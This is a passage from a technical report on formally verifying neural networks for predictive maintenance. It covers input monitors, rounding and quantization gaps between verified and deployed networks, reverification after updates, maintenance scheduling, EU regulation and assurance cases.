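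This makes premise 3 true for every answer the system accepts, provided the check uses the same set as the proof. Checking that each sensor is within its normal range is not enough. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) describes monitors that accept anything inside a box of observed ranges, including corners far from any data. In the earlier example, such a monitor would accept the bearing that is hot and cold at once, which lies outside the hull that the proof covers.

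A system with such a check may seldom answer. With the 1% box and 0.5% noise from the start of this section, it would reject practically every window. Christensen and colleagues instead set their threshold from held-out data, so that the check wrongly rejects a chosen share of ordinary inputs, such as 10%. At one window an hour, that is about 72 rejections in a 30-day month. One method that Lawal and colleagues tested gives no answer when the calibration data are too unlike the new case. Under the strongest shift, it gave no answer in 85% of cases on average.

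If a check can identify the faulty sensor, the system can keep making predictions. Brandt and colleagues replaced the faulty channel with its training average and used a transformer trained with missing channels. Its error was only 3.4% above the level with clean data. However, they assumed that the detector always finds the fault, and slow drift is hard to detect.

Input checks cannot detect when the correct output for a given input has changed. Lawal and colleagues include an air-quality sensor that researchers calibrated before December and then used through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed what those readings meant. The method that refuses unfamiliar cases cannot recognise such a change because the inputs look familiar. It would also miss a stuck temperature sensor on an overheating pump,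 or a new kind of failure that no installed sensor registers. Finding these problems requires evidence from outside the window, such as a second sensor or a technician who opens the housing.

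## Whether the installed device computes the verified network

A verifier works from a file that lists a network's layers and weights, and usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact. The device beside the pump runs a program built from that file. Premise 4 requires both to give the same output for every window. Almost no device meets this requirement exactly, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In practice, engineers need to know whether the difference in output can change a maintenance decision.

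### From the file to the device

*Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, describes the usual route to a small device: engineers train a network, compress its numbers, and then optimise the result for the particular hardware. Several things can change on the way:

| What changes | Example | Typical effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing code | The device scales readings with the wrong constant | Can be many days |
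| Number format | 32-bit numbers replace 64-bit ones | Tiny |
| Order of operations | The chip splits a long sum into four parts | Tiny |
| Compression | 8-bit integers replace 32-bit numbers | Half a cycle or more |
| Compiler and chip | A multiplication and an addition become one step, with one rounding instead of two | Tiny |

The largest errors can come from ordinary programming mistakes. In the pump example, the software scaled a vibration reading of 2.4 to 1.0 by subtracting 2.0 and dividing by 0.4. If the device divides by 0.5, a value meant for another pump model, the network receives 0.8. At a scaled temperature of 0.5, the toy network with the output 90 − 30h₁ + 10h₂ then gives 57 days instead of 45. The proof about the network is still correct, but it starts from scaled readings and doesn't cover the code that scales them.

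Engineers may not know which code is running. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, compared network outputs on Raspberry Pi computers. In one experiment they configured a software library to use a certain set of calculation routines. The library used a different set without reporting an error, and they could see this only in the records of each run.

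### Why the order of additions matters

A standard 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision. Just above 2⁵³, which is about 9 quadrillion, the format can represent only even numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

A network layer adds up hundreds of products, and many chips split such sums into parts that they compute in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software library and the number of windows the device processes at once. On some hardware, the split varies from run to run.

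In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding the output of the ideal network and bounding the output of the installed one. A verifier can allow for every rounding error in its own calculations and still bound only the ideal output. They proved this for interval arithmetic and some of its refinements, using only a sum of known numbers.

A verifier that adds 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right makes no rounding error and gets the correct sum, 2. A device that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds each 1 separately loses both 1s to rounding and outputs 0.

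Szász and colleagues proved that if a device may add numbers in any order, there are always sums for which the verifier's bounds can miss a possible output. They suspect that finding the lowest possible result is NP-hard, and simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not reliably find it. But if the device always uses one known order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding, interval arithmetic does bound the installed network's outputs. Szász and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately build a network that behaves differently on different hardware, and that existing verifiers can miss the difference.

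Fixing the order of operations can help make results identical on different hardware, but *TAO* (2025) describes systems that force identical results as noticeably slower and noticeably more work to engineer. The proof would also depend on details that a routine library update can change.

### When a margin is enough

A network that predicts remaining life has no reason to contain numbers near 2⁵³. For ordinary numbers, engineers can bound the rounding error without knowing the order. When a device adds n numbers, the error is at most about

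(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values)

Here u is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers and 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit ones. For the four numbers above, the formula gives a maximum error of 6, and the actual error is 2. For 510 32-bit numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the maximum is 0.03.

This suggests weakening premise 4 to require only that the device's output differ from the ideal network's by at most a known amount. The verifier then proves a slightly stricter requirement. If rounding can change the estimate by 0.0001 cycles and the tolerance is 10 cycles, it is enough to prove that the ideal network stays within 9.9999 cycles. Few useful requirements would fail because of that difference. However, the bound has to cover the whole network, and later layers can magnify errors from earlier ones.

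In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much rounding matters for image classifiers. A tool with exact arithmetic had guaranteed that no image within a certain distance of a test image would get a different label. Murray searched for images that broke this guarantee when the network ran with 32-bit numbers. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found none at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3. False guarantees appeared only at distances of about 0.000002 or less.

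Murray also built a checker that subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the safety margin. On handwritten digits, the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the checker proved robust fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On a harder set of colour photographs, that share fell from 36% to 17%, and measuring the rounding error with 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 28%. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the checker proved nothing. A bound on rounding error can thus be far larger than the actual error, and a plant that relies on one may be unable to prove requirements that its network meets.

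Most verifiers do not include such a bound. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and CORA among those that assume exact arithmetic. CORA's 45 proofs for the Collins networks therefore concern the ideal networks and need a margin before they apply to a device.

### Counterexamples on the boundary

Rounding also forced the organisers of the 2026 verification competition to change how they check counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample that met the conditions for a violation within a small tolerance. Suppose the output must stay below 14 days, its true maximum is 13.99995 and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool could correctly prove the requirement while another earned points for a false counterexample with an output of 13.99995.

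Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule, under which a counterexample's input must lie exactly in the stated set. The organisers then run the network on that input with one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output breaks the requirement, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported a proof lose points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the requirement, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof keep theirs.

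They call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds. When a result is very close to the limit, using another version of the program or another processor could change the verdict. Fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable, but not necessarily correct. A maintenance engineer can avoid most such disputes by asking for a proof of 13.9 days instead of 14, but the competition has to judge each requirement as written.

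### Compression to 8-bit integers

Rounding is harder to dismiss when the network runs on a microcontroller, a small cheap processor that often has less than 1 MB of memory. The largest Collins network has 262,000 weights and biases, which take up just over 1 MB as 32-bit numbers and a quarter of that as 8-bit integers. Liu and Paaßen (2026), in *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs*, give the conversion as

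integer = round(x/S + Z), limited to the range from −128 to 127

S is the step size and Z shifts the range. For numbers between −1 and 3, S is 4/256 = 0.015625 and Z is −64. Anything above 3 becomes 127, so the device can't distinguish 3.5 from 12.

An 8-bit output covering 0 to 125 cycles moves in steps of 125/256, or about 0.49 cycles. If the ideal estimate is 13.95 cycles, the nearest available value is 14.16, so a system that opens a work order when the estimate falls below 14 does not open one.

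Errors inside the network can be larger. The toy network had to output less than 14 days whenever the scaled vibration x₁ was at least 2.3, and its highest ideal output was 12, at x₁ = 2.3 and x₂ = −1. Suppose the device stores its weights exactly but everything else in 8 bits:

- Each input can be off by 0.008, so h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) can be off by 0.023.
- Storing h₁, which ranges from 0 to 8, adds an error of up to 0.016.
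- The output contains −30h₁, so these errors grow to about 1.2 days.
- Rounding the output adds another 0.2.

The device outputs at most 13.4 days, so the work order still opens. But even in this network, which has only two hidden units, the total error of 1.4 days is almost six times what rounding only the output would cause.

In tests by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, compression to 8 bits changed the label of 2.7% of images for a small classifier, and of 8.0% and 6.8% for two larger ones. For the small classifier, most of the changed labels were ones it had assigned with low confidence. Compression could presumably change a maintenance network's diagnosis in the same way when two faults have similar scores.

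Using 16-bit integers avoids much of the error. Liu and Paaßen found errors about a tenth as large as with 8-bit integers, at similar or better speed, though the weights need twice as much memory. The microcontrollers they studied multiply 16-bit numbers directly but have to unpack 8-bit ones first, so four multiplications take 6 instructions with 16 bits and 12 with 8 bits. *Real-Time Smart Self-Mixing Interferometry Sensor With Embedded Neural Network* (2026) also found little loss with 16 bits. The slope of the line relating predictions to true values, ideally 1, was 0.87 with both 32-bit and 16-bit numbers and 0.84 with 8-bit ones.

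Integers have a clear advantage for verification because adding them is exact as long as the sum fits, so the order doesn't matter. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra switched calculation routines on one chip, all 1,000 outputs of their small 32-bit network changed slightly, although no label did. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs with both sets of routines and on all four devices. But some instructions on x86 chips, the kind in most PCs, cap intermediate sums at 32,767, so the result again depends on which products the chip adds together first. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 should be 36,900 but becomes 32,767.

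### Verifying the code or the integers

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that the device runs. In exact arithmetic, for instance, the activation function x/(1 + |x|) never falls as x rises. With 32-bit numbers, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A strict monotonicity requirement can therefore hold for the ideal function and fail in the code. The example comes from Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, who ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs in C, a language common on microcontrollers. They knew the right answer for each program and allowed each tool 15 minutes of computing time. These are the averages over the eight tools:

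| Programs | Number | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Networks from the verification competition | 331 | 0–3% | 0% |

Overall, 11% of the answers were correct, 3% were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive, so more than a fifth of the definite answers were wrong. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but reported faults that did not exist in another 121. ESBMC solved 162 without a mistake. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 but made ten mistakes, and its 2026 version solved 114 and made none. The networks in the last row have only a few hundred units, so a plant can't yet expect these tools to verify a remaining-life network of realistic size.

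Fixed-point arithmetic is more practical. It stores every number as an integer multiple of a fixed step, so engineers can bound each rounding error in advance and add up the bounds, as in the toy network. Szász and colleagues suggest it as a way to obtain proofs that hold for the installed network. Engineers also have to show that no sum overflows. A 32-bit register can hold the sum of 131,072 products of 8-bit integers, far more than a typical layer needs. Products of 16-bit integers are much larger, and Liu and Paaßen add them in a 64-bit register.

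A verifier can also check the compressed network directly, so compression needs no separate margin. This network has a finite number of possible inputs, but 510 readings with 256 possible values each give about 10¹²²⁸ windows. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete for a fixed number format and linear requirements, so compression doesn't make verification easy in the worst case.

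Engineers might prove a requirement for every network whose weights are close to the original ones, instead of verifying one compressed version. NNV3 can do this, but Tumlin and colleagues tested changes to one layer at a time, whereas compression changes every layer. The general problem is harder than ordinary verification because uncertain weights in successive layers multiply each other. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that its worst case is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, which is at least as hard as 3-SAT and probably harder. The paper also notes that a convolutional network stores each weight once and uses it in many places, so one corrupted memory cell affects every place that weight is used.

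### Retraining and updates

A proof applies to one set of weights, and retraining can change all of them. In an earlier example, the output 100 − 50h₁ − 80h₂ had to be at least 65 days, and its lowest value was 68. If retraining changes the 80 to 90, the lowest output is 64 and the new network fails the requirement, even if it is more accurate on average.

Repeating every proof is often practical. Repeating all 45 proofs for the Collins networks would take about ten minutes at 13 seconds each. It becomes burdensome when the verified set consists of many neighbourhoods. Proofs for the 17,731 training windows of FD001 would take 12 days at one minute each.

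Incremental verification is meant to save some of this work. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines it as reusing results from a network with the same layers and similar weights. The verifier might start with the splits that worked for the old network, but it still has to check the bounds for the new weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of "on" and "off" units that the verifier has already ruled out, but only for new requirements on an unchanged network, so it doesn't help after retraining.

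In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied another shortcut. The verifier takes a set of values at some middle layer and proves that the remaining layers handle all of them correctly. Any later problem whose values at that layer fall inside this set needs no further work. The benefit varied widely, and some networks had little chance of any. Their tool, which decides whether and where to use such sets, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method of this kind.

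Engineers can also work out in advance which updates are harmless. In the example with the 65-day requirement, the lowest output is at least 65 as long as the coefficient of 80 does not rise above 87.5 and nothing else changes. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region of safe values for all the weights of a network together. If retraining takes the weights outside this region, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside it, whatever data or training method produced them. If the region is small, the network may not be able to learn enough from new failures.

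They guarantee average performance on the earlier task, such as accuracy, and they estimate it from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Such a guarantee could protect a fault classifier from forgetting old faults when it learns new ones, but it would not preserve a proof that covers every input in a set.

None of these methods detects a device that missed the update or kept the old scaling constants. A simple check is to feed recorded raw readings into each device after every update and compare its estimates with those of the reference program. With integer arithmetic on suitable chips, the estimates should match exactly. With 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, engineers have to allow a small difference, but the check will still detect a device that outputs 57 days instead of 45.

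## From a correct prediction to a machine that does not fail

A correct warning prevents a failure only if someone repairs the machine in time. Premise 5 therefore depends on spare parts, schedules and people as well as on the network.

### The prevention chain

Suppose 100 of a company's pumps would fail this year without a repair. The sensor data arrive for 99% of them, the network detects 95% of the failures it has data for, and staff act in time on 90% of the warnings. The share of failures prevented is

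0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 85%

Of the roughly 15 remaining failures, about one is due to missing data, five to the network and nine to late action. A perfect network would raise the share of failures prevented only to 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. The company could achieve the same with its present network if staff acted in time on 95% of warnings.

Even 89% may be too high, because it is correct only if staff would respond to the five additional warnings as well as they do to the others. The failures the network misses may be the ones that develop fastest. If staff could act in time on only half of those, a perfect network would prevent 87% of failures.

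### From an estimate to a work order

The company has to decide how much warning it needs. If a new bearing takes 21 days to arrive and the production line stops for maintenance once a week, it may need 28 days' warning. If it keeps a spare bearing, seven days are enough. Keeping a spare makes it easier for the network to predict a failure early enough, especially if its estimates become more accurate as the failure approaches.

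A maintenance planner has to weigh the cost of replacing a bearing too early against the cost of a failure. Suppose a planned replacement costs $2,000 and a bearing lasts about 1,000 days, so each unused day costs about $2. An unexpected failure costs an extra $10,000. Waiting another week saves $14, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a failure in that week is below 14/10,000, or 0.14%. The planner therefore has to replace the bearing long before failure becomes likely. That decision requires the probability of failure before the next maintenance stop, which a single estimate of the remaining days doesn't provide.

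A more sensitive alarm setting can prevent fewer failures if the added false alarms make technicians trust the system less. In the earlier example with 1,000 machines, about five alarms in six were false. Suppose the company lowers its alarm threshold so that the network detects 99% of failures instead of 95%, but the extra false alarms make technicians respond more slowly, so they act in time on only 80% of real warnings. The share of failures prevented then falls from 85% to 78%.

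### Scheduling a fleet with imperfect estimates

*If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, a doctoral thesis by de Pater (2024), provides the most detailed evidence on this step. One of its simulations covers ten years of operation for 20 aircraft, each with two engines and flying once a day. The engine data come from a simulated NASA dataset, and a convolutional network estimates each engine's remaining life after every flight.

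The scheduling rule has two main settings, an alarm threshold of 49 days and a safety factor of 0.44. When the estimate falls to the threshold or below, the alarm starts the planning. The planner then multiplies the estimate by the safety factor and tries to schedule maintenance within that many days. For example, an estimate of 45 days gives a target of about 20 days. An optimisation program chose both settings to minimise long-term cost, assuming that a failure costs five times as much as a planned task.

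Maintenance capacity is limited. Each aircraft has a maintenance slot every 10 to 20 days, preparation takes at least a week, and the whole fleet has room for only one additional engine task a day. These are the average results over ten years:

| | Network's estimates | Perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failures | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| Planned engine tasks | 819.7 | 739.0 |
| Rescheduled tasks | 67.3 | 2.2 |

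Perfect estimates reduced total cost by 19.7%. Under de Pater's cost assumptions, less than 40% of this saving comes from avoiding failures. The largest part comes from doing fewer planned tasks, because the safety factor makes the airline service many engines earlier than necessary.

In one ten-year simulation run, 12 engines failed. At the time of the alarm, the network had overestimated the remaining life of all 12, by 4 to 24 days. Because of the safety factor, every target day still fell before the failure. For example, the network estimated 45 days for an engine that had 21 left. Its target day was day 122, and it failed on day 124. Maintenance by the target day would have prevented all 12 failures, but six of the aircraft had no slot before that day, and for the other six another engine had already taken the day's capacity.

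de Pater concludes that more slots or more capacity would reduce failures. Better estimates would help too, since the planner could then raise the alarm earlier without having to reschedule so often. In the simulation with perfect estimates, the alarm came 70 days ahead, which left time to find another slot. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of better estimates and a scheduling rule that only they make practical.

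Estimates of remaining life that include uncertainty can help with timing replacements. In a separate simulation of 50 aircraft with one engine each, the best time for a replacement was usually near the early end of the 99% interval for remaining life. The fleet averaged 0.003 engine failures in ten years, compared with 61.6 under preventive maintenance without estimates, and the cost was 53% lower. The two simulations used different fleets and planning methods, so the difference between 0.003 and 13.6 failures does not measure the value of the intervals. Both simulations assume that a serviced engine is sound and that mechanics make no mistakes.

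### Designs that need less from the network

A company can also change the rest of the system so that the network's mistakes matter less.

The simplest way to catch failures that produce no warning is to keep the scheduled inspections. In the prevention chain, six of the 100 failures produce no warning because data are missing or the network misses them. If inspectors find 80% of these and staff act in time on 90% of what they find, the share of failures prevented rises from 85% to 89%, the same as with a perfect network. But inspections are expensive. According to de Pater, about 70% of aircraft inspections find no fault, which is a large part of why people want to replace them.

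A separate protective shutdown limits the damage when other measures fail. For example, a switch with its own temperature sensor could stop the pump at 95°C, whatever the network predicts. This does little for reliability, because the pump still stops unexpectedly, but it can prevent a fire. If the switch shared the network's sensor, a stuck sensor could disable both the warning and the shutdown. A protective shutdown suits only machines that are safe to stop, which include most pumps but not the only engine on an aircraft in flight.

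Simple rules can check the network's output. A rule that opens a work order whenever the temperature is very high would have caught the overheated bearing in the earlier example, and engineers can see without a verifier that it works for every input. If a plant keeps its old vibration alarm and lets the network add warnings but not remove them, the new system catches everything the old alarm would have, as long as technicians still respond.

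Some output rules introduce problems of their own. A program could keep its estimate of a pump's remaining life from rising by always showing the lowest estimate since the last repair. After one faulty reading, it might then keep showing two days of remaining life for a healthy pump until someone resets the estimate. Output rules, like written requirements, also cover only the problems that engineers thought of, so the run-time input checks described earlier are still needed.

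### Checking a digital twin against contracts

A digital twin is a software model of a particular machine that engineers keep up to date with the machine's data. In *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, Naeem and Seceleanu (2025) checked a neural network that serves as the digital twin of a boiler heated by a wood burner. They wrote 14 contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee. One is that if there is enough water, the low-water alarm stays off and the burner receives no signal to shut down.

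The check has three steps:

1. A program runs the network on a set of simulated scenarios and records its outputs.
2. It smooths the inputs and outputs by averaging each over several time steps.
3. It feeds the results to UPPAAL, a model checker, which looks for a state that breaks a contract.

The paper reports three breaches. The predicted boiler temperature stayed constant while the burner cooled, the network signalled that wood was needed when there was plenty, and a false low-water alarm shut down the burner. The shutdown shows why false alarms matter when software acts on them without a person checking them first.

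The model checker explores every possible state of a model that contains the contracts and the recorded outputs, but not the network itself. The method therefore checks only the simulated runs, as an ordinary test does, and does not prove how the network will behave in other runs. Because the model leaves out the network, the method works for any network design.

The formulas can also differ from the requirements they are meant to check. The written contract for the boiler only forbids its temperature from rising while the burner cools, so a constant temperature satisfies it. The published query for a burner that is heating up requires the boiler's temperature to rise too, which is stricter than the contract, so the researchers probably applied a similarly strict rule to cooling. Another query, meant to find false alarms, has the form "if there is enough water, the alarm is on or the burner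 is off". This is also true whenever there is too little water, so the query can report a breach where there is none. It should be "there is enough water, and the alarm is on or the burner is off".

Naeem and Seceleanu suggest checking the contracts while the network is in operation, because the checks are fast. A breach would then trigger a fallback, such as an inspection, and the earlier tests' partial coverage of inputs would matter less.

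### What standards and law require

As of late 2026, none of the main standards and EU laws on this subject requires a formal proof for a neural network. Whether they cover maintenance software depends mostly on what happens if the software fails to give a warning.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The last column applies the 3/n rule from the section on testing:

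| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Cases without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

For functions that work continuously, the limit falls from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Purely advisory software falls outside the standard unless someone relies on it to reduce a risk to people, as a plant does if it cancels a safety inspection because a network monitors the machine. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof of software at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at level 4, where a supplier must justify omitting it. These recommendations were written for conventional software.

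The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives guidance on AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It is relevant to maintenance advice only where safety depends on that advice. According to the certification company Nemko, a technical report offers information and good practice but imposes no requirements. The planned successor to TR 5469 is TS 22440. The comment period on a committee draft of its Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed in April 2026.

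In aviation, EASA published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works with them. This includes systems that advise maintenance engineers, if safety depends on the advice. The paper sets objectives of the kind that the ForMuLA project tried to turn into formulas, and it treats formal methods as one possible way to meet them.

The EU's AI Act places its main obligations on "high-risk" systems. An AI component of a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could harm people or property. Software can therefore be a safety component even if it only advises a technician who makes every decision.

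The definition of a safety function in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency. But a system also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's draft excludes purely financial loss but includes damage to property. It is unclear how the draft applies to a seized bearing that destroys a pump, which causes both.

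The amendment also moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether retraining a network on new failures counts as such a change. The Act requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but does not specify how a supplier must demonstrate them.

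Factory machines fall under a separate law, the EU's Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. Under the July amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover maintenance software only if it is a high-risk safety component or itself a regulated product. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The EU similarly requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components in aviation.

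### Assurance cases

Since no single method covers all five premises, engineers can combine the evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence and stated assumptions. For the pump, the five premises can serve as the smaller claims:

| Premise | Evidence before use | Monitoring in use |
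|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirement captures what maintenance needs | Review of past failures | Failures without a warning, even though the network met its requirement |
| 2. The network meets the requirement | Formal proof | Repeat the proof after retraining |
| 3. Field inputs stay in the verified set | Tests with field data and sensor faults | Share of windows that the input check rejects |
| 4. The device computes the same function | Comparison with the reference program | Same comparison after every update |
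| 5. Acting on the output prevents the failure | Trial of the whole repair process | Time from warning to repair |

Tests of the complete system support the main claim directly, because they can reveal a problem that nobody assigned to any of the five.

Critics object that such a document can hide its weak premises. A reader impressed by a proof with a million checked branches may overlook that premise 5 has only one sentence about spare parts to support it. A longer document is also more likely to contain a false claim, because 20 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true have only an 82% chance of all being true. The people who write the case usually also want the system approved.

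In 2006 a Nimrod, a conventional British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, a type of assurance case, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that the weak links exist whether or not anyone writes them down. Without a case, the claim about spare parts might never be stated, and no reviewer could ask for the delivery records. That is a good reason to write one, but it does not ensure that anyone reads it critically. For example, the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and the review criticised that adviser too.

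A more dependable safeguard is to state in advance which observations would refute each claim and what the plant will do if they occur. For premise 5, the plant might commit to restoring its old inspection schedule if more than 5% of repairs in any quarter miss the deadline on the work order. The US railway regulator's limits on track defects work this way. The plant can check its own records against such a rule without judging how persuasive the rest of the document is.
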